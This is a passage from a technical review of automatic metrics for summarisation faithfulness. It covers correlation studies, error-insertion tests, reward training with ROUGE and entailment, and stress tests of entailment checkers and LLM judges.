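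Durmus and colleagues also measured how often each metric identified the more faithful of two systems. They did this for all 16 systems and again for those that were both faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5) and abstractive (with a density below 30).

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful, abstractive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 57% | 27% |
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
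| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Model trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

On the faithful, abstractive systems, which included the best of the time, both purpose-built metrics did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The group is small and its systems have similar ratings, so 38% may not differ reliably from chance. But a developer choosing between two such systems would have gained nothing from either metric, even though overall accuracy was about 80%.

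The model in the last row was trained on FactCC's artificially corrupted sentences and penalised whenever an extra component could predict density from its internal representation. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with density. It got 59% on the faithful, abstractive systems, compared with 28% for the same model trained without the penalty. Reducing the dependence on copying therefore helped a lot, though the result is still not far above guessing.

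Copying text from the source does not guarantee a faithful summary either. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, examined 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems had made from CNN/DailyMail articles, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. One article says that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that "that's why" an Indian army team will go up to collect it. The summary omits the sentence about trash, so the team seems to be going because climbers fail to reach the top.

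Most of the 30.3% would not count as unfaithful in the strict sense. In 15.4% of the summaries, a pronoun or phrase had no clear referent, and in 10.7%, a sentence had lost the context it depended on. Both annotators found another kind of misleading selection in 4.9%. Only about 5% contained a wrong reference or a false connection that the source contradicts or does not support. That rate is low for summaries of this period and fits the general link between copying and faithfulness.

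These summaries also consist entirely of text from their articles, like the copying half of the invented example. Within this group, ROUGE-2 had almost no correlation (0.04 in absolute value) with the number of problem types in a summary. BERTScore precision did better, at 0.37, but mainly because of missing context and unclear references, and its correlation with wrong references was 0.08. The two systems that chose their text to maximise ROUGE against the reference had the most problems, and the baseline that takes an article's first three sentences had the fewest.

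### Few systems and easy comparisons

A system-level correlation has only as many data points as there are systems. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) estimated the resulting uncertainty by randomly resampling systems and articles with replacement and recomputing the correlation many times. On SummEval, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation with relevance ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 might therefore put 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order, although Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely.

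The choice of systems contributes more to this uncertainty than the choice of articles. Deutsch and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals from half of the systems and articles and checked them against the other half. On SummEval, the intervals contained the other half's correlation 98% of the time when they resampled both systems and articles, but only 70% of the time when they resampled articles alone.

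Their intervals are for correlations with relevance, but correlations with consistency are calculated from equally few systems. A standard formula gives an interval of about 0.5 to 0.85 for ROUGE-3's correlation of 0.71 with consistency. Even that interval is optimistic, because 0.71 was the highest correlation with consistency among the 30 measures in the table, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

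The systems in these datasets also differ a lot in quality, which makes them easy to rank. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the same three researchers surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They then recomputed ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings of content using only pairs of systems whose scores were that close, which is the comparison researchers actually make. The correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm, a similar dataset with 25 systems. These are rough estimates, because only about a fifth of the 120 pairs on SummEval were that close.

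Correlations between metrics are also higher when the summaries span a wide range of scores. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, generated hundreds of extractive summaries for each CNN/DailyMail article. BERTScore and ROUGE-2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 over the full range of scores, but between 0.32 and 0.41 within each third of that range. The metrics also agreed less when the reference was more abstractive.

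A metric can separate good systems from bad ones without measuring what a summary asserts. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*, found that matching only noun phrases correlated with human ratings nearly as well as ROUGE did on a 2008 dataset. Noun phrases show what a summary is about, so matching them correctly gives low scores to systems that often miss the topic. But two summaries on the same topic can make opposite claims.

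Dai and colleagues give further reasons for caution. To cover a range of quality, one benchmark included models trained for only 250 steps, which any metric should be able to tell from fully trained ones. In another benchmark, RoSE, reference-based metrics correlated better with the ratings of human judges who had also seen the reference, and sometimes correlated negatively with the ratings of judges who had not. Results also may not carry over to other subjects. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Ramprasad and colleagues in which entailment-based and question-based metrics had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgments on news, but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

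They propose testing a metric in stages of increasing difficulty. It should first detect serious errors that researchers have inserted, then rank systems of mixed quality, then rank the best current systems, and finally match human choices between individual summaries and identify finer errors. ROUGE-3 largely failed Ernst and colleagues' version of the first stage but did well at the second on SummEval.

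### Word overlap on hotel descriptions

A more recent result in favour of overlap avoids several of these problems. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel "highlights", short promotional sentences that a language model writes from a hotel's description. They compared each highlight with the description rather than a reference text, and computed correlations over single outputs instead of system averages.

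Each of 120 highlights was rated by the share of annotators who noticed a hallucination, with 19 to 22 annotators per highlight after removing those who failed an attention check. The simplest score, word overlap between highlight and description, had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with these ratings (ignoring the sign, since more overlap went with fewer reported hallucinations). BERTScore reached 0.58, BLEU 0.51, a recent entailment model 0.67 and an older one only 0.08. With 120 items, the 0.63 has a margin of error of a little over 0.1, so simple overlap and the better entailment model did about equally well.

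The correlation was 0.55 for overlap in adjectives and 0.41 for nouns, but only 0.05 for names. A highlight that calls a hotel "pet-friendly" when the description never mentions pets adds a new word, which lowers the score. Overlap seems to have been much less useful for detecting wrong names.

Schmidtová and colleagues then collected a second set of 496 highlights, in which two annotators marked each error and its type. Here the correlations were far lower:

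| Measure | Not in the description | Misleading | Contradicts the description | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.13 | 0.06, wrong direction | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Entailment | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Schmidtová and colleagues attribute the drop to the coarser labels, since each highlight had only two annotators. The labels were also poor, as only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks and 32 of a sample of 60 marked errors were not errors. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that overlap fails. The 0.63 does not show that overlap detects contradictions, because it concerns only hallucinations, which the first group of annotators labelled separately. Contradictions made up only 7% of highlights, but they were the errors most often judged to have a serious effect on the business.

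The strong result therefore applies when short outputs are compared with their source and the main fault is added material. Pagnoni and colleagues similarly found in their error analysis that the correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore came mainly from out-of-article and grammatical errors.

### When an overlap score can serve as a screen

A correlation that comes entirely from copying can still help someone decide which outputs to read first. In the invented example, someone who reads only the 100 summaries with low overlap will find 50 of the 60 unfaithful ones, or 83%, with half the reading. This works even though the score is uninformative within each half. But half of the flagged summaries are faithful, and 10% of the unflagged ones are unfaithful.

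This use depends on the mix of outputs. If every summary comes from one system that always rephrases, the score in the example saves no work. The score would also needlessly flag most outputs from a newer system that rephrases accurately. Anyone using the score therefore needs human labels for a sample of outputs from the system in question, to check that the low-overlap outputs in that sample contain more errors.

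The type of error matters as much as the mix. Comparing the output's words with the source's is a reasonable first check for invented amenities, dates or quotations, which usually add words that the source lacks, but a poor check for reversed rulings, swapped names and lost context, which can leave nearly every word in place. People should therefore still review outputs with high overlap where such errors could do serious harm.

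## Experiments that edit the text or train on the score

Correlation studies use existing outputs, so their results depend on which systems are included, how much those systems copy and how good the labels are. Experiments that change the texts or the systems can avoid much of this dependence. Researchers have inserted known errors into texts to see whether the scores fall, and have trained systems to raise a score to see whether the outputs become more faithful.

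### Inserting errors by program

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, set out five conditions for a valid factuality metric:

- *Boundedness*: scores lie between that of an unrelated summary and that of the reference.
- *Sensitivity*: the score falls as factual errors increase.
- *Robustness*: this holds for every type of error.
- *Generality*: it also holds across different kinds of text.
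- *Human correlation*: the score agrees with human judgments of factuality.

They tested ten metrics on 500 reference summaries each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries. A program inserted up to three errors into each summary. Entity errors change a name or pronoun, so that the "Irish Taoiseach" becomes the "French Taoiseach". Other errors negate a verb or reverse an adjective, so that "powerful" drugs become "weak" ones. Every metric compared the summary with its source. These are average scores on XSum, multiplied by 100:

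| Metric and type of error | No edits | Up to 1 error | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, entity | 10.61 | 10.49 | 10.40 | 10.33 | 5.44 |
| ROUGE-1, other | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| BERTScore, entity | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | 80.08 |
| BERTScore, other | 83.76 | 83.56 | 83.38 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| FEQA, entity | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | 1.18 |
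| FEQA, other | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | 1.18 |

On XSum, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both rise as a program negates verbs and reverses adjectives. Both are almost flat on CNN/DailyMail, where ROUGE-1 goes from 14.33 to 14.38, and both fall on SAMSum.

The F1 formula probably explains the rise. If 15 words of a 20-word summary match a 400-word article, its ROUGE-1 is $30/420$, or 0.071. If the article contains an unmatched "not", adding "not" to the summary adds a match and raises the score to $32/421$, or 0.076. A long article will usually contain an unmatched "not", but a short chat may lack one, which would explain why the scores fell on SAMSum.

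BERTScore fell with both types of error on all three datasets. Gabriel and colleagues report correlations of −0.99 or −1.00 between the number of errors and the average BERTScore, but each uses only three averages and doesn't show how large the effect is. With up to three entity errors, BERTScore on XSum fell by 0.55 points, which is 15% of the gap to the score of an unrelated summary. FEQA, the question-answering metric, fell by 45% of the corresponding gap for entity errors but only 7% for the other type.

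Gabriel and colleagues also annotated 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries written by T5, a pretrained text-to-text model. A valid metric should correlate negatively with the level of error in these summaries. BERTScore had a correlation of −0.17 on XSum and 0.03 on SAMSum. They take the SAMSum result as a sign that BERTScore can rise with errors in real outputs, but the correlation is not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.64$). FEQA, which had responded strongly to inserted entity errors, had correlations of 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum.

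Noisy labels may explain part of this drop. Three annotators reached an alpha of only 0.32 on a sample of 30 summaries, and a single annotator labelled most of the rest. Inserted errors are also an easier test in one respect, because the rest of the summary stays the same, while real summaries also differ in length, topic and wording, all of which affect the score.

### Pairs that differ by one error

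For *BUMP* (2022), Ma, Cao and colleagues had annotators edit CNN/DailyMail reference summaries by hand. Each edit introduced one error with as little change as possible, which produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. In one summary about football clubs' quotas, "homegrown players" became "foreign players". The researchers specified the type of error for 693 pairs and let the annotators choose it for the other 196.

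Each metric scored both versions against the article. The middle columns of this table show how often each metric scored the original higher than the edited version, and the last column shows its AUROC over all the summaries with specified errors.

| Metric | Prefers original, specified errors | Prefers original, free choice | AUROC, specified errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0.51 |
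| ROUGE-2 precision | 67.2% | 68.9% | 0.53 |
| BERTScore precision | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.55 |
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 93.4% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 84.0% | 85.7% | 0.72 |

The type of error matters a great deal for word overlap. When an annotator brought in a person or thing that the article does not mention, BLEU preferred the original 87% of the time and ROUGE-2 did so 86% of the time. When the annotator gave a sentence a wrong verb using information from the article, the figures were 40% and 52%. (A tie counts as a failure, so BLEU did not necessarily prefer the false version in the other 60%.)

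BERTScore's 81% and its AUROC of 0.55 look contradictory, but they answer different questions. The first compares two versions of one summary, and the second compares summaries of different articles, whose scores vary for many reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If the scores are normally distributed and an error lowers them by $d$ standard deviations on average, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

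where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a drop of about 0.18 standard deviations, while QAFactEval's 0.72 corresponds to about 0.8. BERTScore can therefore often tell which of two nearly identical sentences is wrong, but it is almost useless for deciding whether a single summary contains an error.

Edited summaries differ from what systems typically write. Ma and colleagues found that a summariser built on BART tended to assign them lower probabilities than its own outputs. Metrics were also worse at classifying them, with AUROCs mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 for most metrics on machine-written CNN/DailyMail summaries. This may be partly because a one-word edit barely changes how much a summary copies, so copying no longer provides an indirect clue to faithfulness. Tests with inserted errors therefore show what a score responds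 to, but not how well it will do on a particular system's outputs.

### Which matches produce the total

Breaking the total score down into its matches helps explain why an error has a small effect. In *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*, the published version of their 2020 study, Deutsch and Roth (2021) treat ROUGE-1 and BERTScore as two ways of pairing words in a summary with words in a reference. Each pair's weight is 1 for ROUGE and the similarity of the two words' vectors for BERTScore. The contribution of a category of words, such as nouns, is the total weight of its pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs.

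| Matched words | ROUGE-1, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words and phrases | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords, such as "the" | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Numbers | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Verb together with its subject or object | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

TAC 2008 is a collection of news summaries from an evaluation that followed DUC. The columns add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. For example, "the" in "the trampoline" is both a stopword and part of a noun phrase.

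The last row comes closest to capturing who did what, and it contributes almost nothing. This definition of information is narrow, because a true paraphrase may not count if its verb has no match. A second analysis avoids this problem by using annotations that mark which phrases in the TAC summaries express the same information. On average, matches between such phrases made up at most 25% of ROUGE-1 and 15% of BERTScore. The rest came from phrases with different meanings that happened to contain the same words or words with similar vectors.

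The effect of one error is easy to calculate. If a summary and its reference each have 50 words, about the average length on CNN/DailyMail, and 25 words match, the ROUGE-1 score is 0.50.

- Replacing a matching name or number with a wrong one lowers the score to $48/100$, or 0.48.
- Deleting a matching "the" lowers it to $48/99$, or 0.485.
- Inserting a "not" that the reference lacks lowers it to $50/101$, or 0.495.

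Leaving out "the" lowers the score three times as much as reversing the meaning of a sentence. In BERTScore, a wrong name whose similarity to the right one is 0.7 lowers the precision of a 50-token text by 0.3/50, or 0.006.

### When a false text is worded like the reference

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, compared BERTScore's response to errors with its response to wording. In one of their datasets, each German sentence comes with a faulty machine translation into English, a corrected version of that translation, and an independent human translation. They ran the test in two ways:

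- With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore had to prefer the corrected version to the faulty one. These two are worded alike, so the main difference is the error. BERTScore was right 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of error.
- With the corrected version as the reference, BERTScore had to prefer the independent translation to the faulty one. Now the faulty translation is worded like the reference and the good one is not. BERTScore was right only 44% to 50% of the time for most types of error, and 73% of the time when the machine had left a word untranslated.

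BLEU did worse, with less than 50% in the first test and less than 13% in the second. The second test is the choice between outputs A and B in the court example, where A reverses the ruling but keeps the reference's wording, and B reports the ruling correctly in different words. BERTScore registers errors, but a difference in wording can easily affect the score more.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the broadest set of edits. They damaged human-written texts by increasing amounts and checked whether each metric's average score fell at every step. Most metrics passed most of the tests, and the list of failures does not include negation or swapped names. However, a metric could pass even if its score fell only slightly, so these results are consistent with the small effects in GO FIGURE and BUMP.

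Two of the best-known failures concern summary quality more than faithfulness. When He and colleagues cut off the ends of CNN/DailyMail summaries, BERTScore's precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so F1 did not drop. When they submitted the whole article as its own summary, BERTScore recall was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the human summary. A metric of summary quality should penalise both. But an article copied in full is faithful to itself, and shortening a summary usually removes claims instead of adding false ones, so these results don't count against BERTScore as a measure of faithfulness.

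The BARTScore results are more relevant because they involve changes that should not make a text more faithful. Repeating the last four words of a summary thirty times raised its source-to-output score from −1.38 to −1.09. The metric also gave higher scores to outputs from the model it was built on. A scorer based on BART rated BART's summaries above T5's, while scorers based on T5 did the opposite, probably because each model assigns higher probability to its own family's wording.

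He and colleagues also used a program to search for small changes that BERTScore would not penalise. In one translation, the program changed "seven" coworkers to "eight", and the score rose by 0.28%. When they turned such changes into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore failed to penalise the changes in only some of the sentences. These examples show that BERTScore can fail to penalise a wrong number, but they don't show that it usually does.

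### Training on ROUGE

Edits test one change at a time, and a researcher has to think of each change first. Training a system on a score reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes no researcher thought of. The system may then produce texts unlike those that human judges rated when researchers validated the metric, so the correlation with human ratings measured on earlier outputs may no longer hold.

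Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE as a reward. For each article $x$, their system writes two summaries, one by always choosing the most probable next word ($\hat{y}$) and one by sampling words at random according to their probabilities ($y^s$). The program computes the reward $r$ of each by comparing it with the reference, and the training loss is

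$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y})-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t},\,x\big)$$

Minimising this loss makes the sampled summary's words more probable if the summary has the higher ROUGE score and less probable if it has the lower one. The loss does not depend on whether the article supports the summary.

Training on the ROUGE reward alone raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail to 41.16, from 38.30 with ordinary training, which rewards predicting the reference word by word. Paulus and colleagues warned that a system could raise ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant, and they also trained a version on a mixture of the two losses, which scored 39.87. Training on the reward alone hurt readability, so the version with the highest ROUGE-1 was not the most readable. This result is about readability, not faithfulness.

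Evidence about faithfulness comes from captioning and medicine, and it is mixed. Training on CIDEr increased hallucination in three of the five captioning systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested. In radiology, training on ROUGE made reports more accurate.

### A factual reward for radiology reports

A radiologist writes detailed findings about an X-ray and then a short summary of them. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, trained systems to write the summary from the findings, using about 270,000 chest reports from two hospitals. In their example, the patient has a pneumothorax (air around the lung). A summary stating that there is none gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.77, while a correct one gets 0.44.

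Their factual reward relies on a rule-based program that reads a summary and records whether it reports each of several conditions, such as pneumonia or a pneumothorax. If $v_i$ is the entry for condition $i$ in the radiologist's summary and $\hat{v}_i$ the entry in the system's, the reward is the share of the $m$ entries that agree:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i=\hat{v}_i]$$

This score measures agreement with the radiologist's summary rather than strict faithfulness to the findings. Omitting a condition lowers the score as much as inventing one. To evaluate whole systems, the study used the same program to compute an F1 score for each condition and averaged the results. All the systems trained with a reward also kept the ordinary training loss.

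| Training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual F1, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 about 70% as much as the factual reward did. The true difference may be even smaller, because the same program computes both the factual reward and factual F1, which favors systems trained on that reward.

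This is an exception to ROUGE's poor record, partly because of the task. The ordinary system often wrote "no significant interval change" whatever the findings were. The phrase appeared in 34% of its summaries at Stanford, compared with 17% of the radiologists'. A system that stops doing this and names the patient's conditions will match more of the reference and get more of the facts right. Radiology summaries also cover a limited range of facts in fairly uniform language, and the system can read the findings they summarise. Most of XSum's references contain facts missing from the article, so rewarding a system for matching them encourages guessing.

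Two radiologists compared the summaries for 50 Stanford reports without knowing which system had written them. On factual correctness and completeness, they preferred the system trained with both rewards in 31% of comparisons and the ordinary system in 14%, with the rest tied. On fluency, they preferred the ordinary system by 33% to 7%. They did not rate the system trained on ROUGE alone, so the only evidence of its factual gain is the program's F1 score.

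### Rewarding entailment

A reward can also compare the summary with its source. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded summaries that an entailment model classified as following from the article. This training changes how the system writes, whereas Maynez and colleagues had used entailment to choose among finished summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, had combined an entailment reward with ROUGE, but their entailment reward compared the summary with the reference, and their raters judged relevance and readability.

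For a complete summary $y$ of an article $x$, the reward adds up to

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the system in training and $\pi_0$ is the summariser it started from. The second term penalises summaries that the original system would have found improbable. Roit and colleagues included it because a system trained only on entailment could succeed by copying the article or by saying very little.

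They trained a large version of T5 on XSum, once with a weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) and once with a stronger one ($\alpha=0.2$). Three people then rated each summary for a sample of 100 articles.

| | Ordinary training | Entailment reward, stronger penalty | Entailment reward, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
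| Covers the important content, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens also in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

The summaries did become shorter and closer to the article's wording. With the weak penalty, they were almost a fifth shorter, and the share of their tokens that also occur in the article rose by six percentage points. But the copied passages remained short, and the raters found that the new summaries covered the important content better.

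Shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong, but that probably explains only part of the improvement. If every token had the same independent chance of introducing an error, cutting summaries from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would raise the fully supported share from 27.3% to $0.273^{\,17.7/21.7}$, or about 35%. Raters judged 57% of the shorter summaries to be fully supported. The calculation is crude, since errors cluster in names and numbers, but the gap between 35% and 57% is large.

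ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points while the share of supported summaries doubled. Maynez and colleagues had found the same conflict when selecting summaries by entailment. The entailment model correctly detected the improvement but greatly overestimated how many summaries were supported. After training, it accepted 94.7% of the summaries, whereas people judged only 56.6% of the same summaries supported. Part of this gap comes from the strict instructions, which told raters to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The gap was 37 points before training and 38 after, so these results show no sign that the system learned to exploit the model's mistakes. A longer training run or a weaker entailment model might have produced a different result.

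### Rewarding what people prefer

Another option is to learn the reward from human ratings. Böhm and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, examined ratings of 2,500 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and found that ROUGE scores were of little use for identifying the summaries people liked. They trained a model to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference summary. Systems trained with its predictions as the reward got significantly higher human ratings than the best systems of the time.

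Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used comparisons instead of ratings. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict the log odds of their choice, and a summariser was then trained to raise the predicted value. Roit and colleagues later scored the published summaries alongside those of their own systems:

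| System, on Reddit posts | ROUGE-L | Entailed, according to the model | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ordinary training | 29.1 | 94.1% | 27.7 |
| T5, entailment reward | 29.1 | 99.4% | 26.6 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, learned preferences | 25.5 | 94.6% | 37.1 |

The system trained on preferences has the lowest ROUGE-L, so its reward led it away from the references. Its summaries are about a third longer than T5's, yet the entailment model labels almost the same share as entailed. That may be a small gain in faithfulness, because longer summaries have more room for errors, but the systems started from different pretrained models, which could also have caused it. People who choose the better summary also weigh coverage, clarity and style, so a reward learned from their choices can measure quality better than ROUGE does without measuring faithfulness separately.

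## Stress tests of the purpose-built replacements

The entailment model that Roit and colleagues used as a reward detected an improvement that ROUGE missed, but it also accepted far more summaries than people did. Researchers have built many similar checkers to replace similarity scores. A checker estimates whether the source supports the text, so an unfaithful reference cannot distort its score. However, many checkers still depend heavily on how many words the source and the text share.

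### Entailment checkers

An entailment model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely it is that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train these models on large sets of labelled sentence pairs, such as SNLI and MNLI. Summaries and articles have many sentences, so a checker also needs a rule for combining the estimates. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, scored a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1,\dots,s_n$ against a document $D$ as

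$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $N(d,s)$ is the probability that document sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s$. The rule takes a maximum over the document because one supporting sentence is enough, and an average over the summary because every sentence in it needs support.

Falke and colleagues used this entailment score to choose among alternative summaries from one system. They tested it on 107 articles, each with five alternative summaries that included both correct and incorrect ones. The system's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Choosing by entailment reduced this to 28.0% with a model built on BERT and to 38% or 39% with two weaker models, but raised it with two others. In a second test, on 100 new articles, choosing with ESIM, one of the weaker models, raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%, a difference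 that could easily be due to chance.

In one of their examples, the article reports that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. The summary says "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". This is false, but every word comes from the source sentence, in the same order, which may explain why all five entailment models gave it a probability of at least 96%.

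Falke and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues suspected that entailment models accept a hypothesis when its words come from the premise. They built a test set, HANS, in which this shortcut and two related ones often give the wrong answer. In an invented example, the premise is "The lawyer who sued the judge resigned" and the hypothesis is "The judge resigned". Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS.

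Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. If most training pairs with high word overlap are cases of entailment, a model can do well by relying on overlap without learning to work out who did what. It will also do well on an ordinary test set, which has the same pattern. When researchers then use the model to check summaries, its judgments still depend on overlap, which is also what ROUGE measures.

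### FactCC and SummaC

One remedy is to train on errors like those that summarisers make. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this to build FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. A program made about a million training examples from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. It labelled the original sentences and machine-made paraphrases of them as consistent. If it swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not", it labelled the result as inconsistent. BERT was trained to predict these labels given the whole article.

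FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 real summary sentences. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing gets 50%. The same BERT model got 51.5% when trained on MNLI and 52.1% when trained on a fact-checking dataset.

FactCC's training examples are produced by rule, and most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are hard to produce that way. The examples also reward checking for copied text, since an exact copy of an article sentence is always labelled consistent. This may partly explain why Durmus and colleagues later found that FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with copying than with human ratings.

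Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, returned to ordinary entailment models and blamed the earlier failures on length. Models trained on pairs of sentences do badly when the premise is a whole article. In their example, a model given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the document supports the third sentence. Scoring each pair of sentences separately reveals the problem. These are the entailment probabilities for each pair:

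| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The column maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 average 0.67. Without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985. Falke and colleagues had also averaged the column maxima, so splitting the text cannot be the whole reason for SummaC's better results. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% over six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods.

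Averaging over sentences can hide an error in a long summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, although the summary is unfaithful by the strict definition. Comparing a summary sentence with one source sentence at a time can also penalise a faithful summary. Suppose a source reads "The court rejected the appeal. The judges all agreed." The summary "The court unanimously rejected the appeal" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so its highest score against either one could be low.

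### Trained checkers, lists of claims and LLM judges

Later checkers use larger models and more varied training data. AlignScore (2023) splits up the texts and scores the pieces with a version of RoBERTa trained further on a range of tasks. MiniCheck (2024) is a family of small models trained largely on synthetic examples. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 human-written entailment examples and 21,000 examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model.

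Another approach breaks the output into separate claims and checks each one. FActScore (2023) is the best-known example, and its score is the share of claims that a knowledge source supports. Output C from the court example, "The court unanimously rejected the appeal on Monday", contains three claims: that the court rejected the appeal, that it did so on Monday, and that it was unanimous. The source supports two of them, so the score is 2/3. A single score for the whole sentence would not show which part was wrong.

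*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes these systems as checking claims against retrieved evidence. FActScore therefore measures whether claims are correct according to that evidence, rather than whether they are faithful to a document the model was given. The same method works for faithfulness if the document serves as the evidence. But the score is the share of claims that are supported, which does not penalise omissions, so a system can raise it by saying less.

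An LLM judge needs no special training. It is a large language model prompted with the source and the output to decide whether the source supports the output, or to give a score. Judges can be expensive. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimates that checking its benchmark's examples could cost $100 with GPT-4 but as little as $1 with a small model.

### Easy and hard cases

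*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024; revised November 2025) tested six metrics for dependence on superficial features: QuestEval, which compares answers to questions; SummaC-Conv; AlignScore; MiniCheck; UniEval, a trained model that treats evaluation as a yes-or-no question; and an LLM judge using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024.

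The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human labels of faithfulness from surface features alone, such as word overlap, then applied it to summaries from other datasets, including many written by large language models. They classed the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence scores as medium. They classed the rest as easy if the network's prediction was right and hard if it was wrong.

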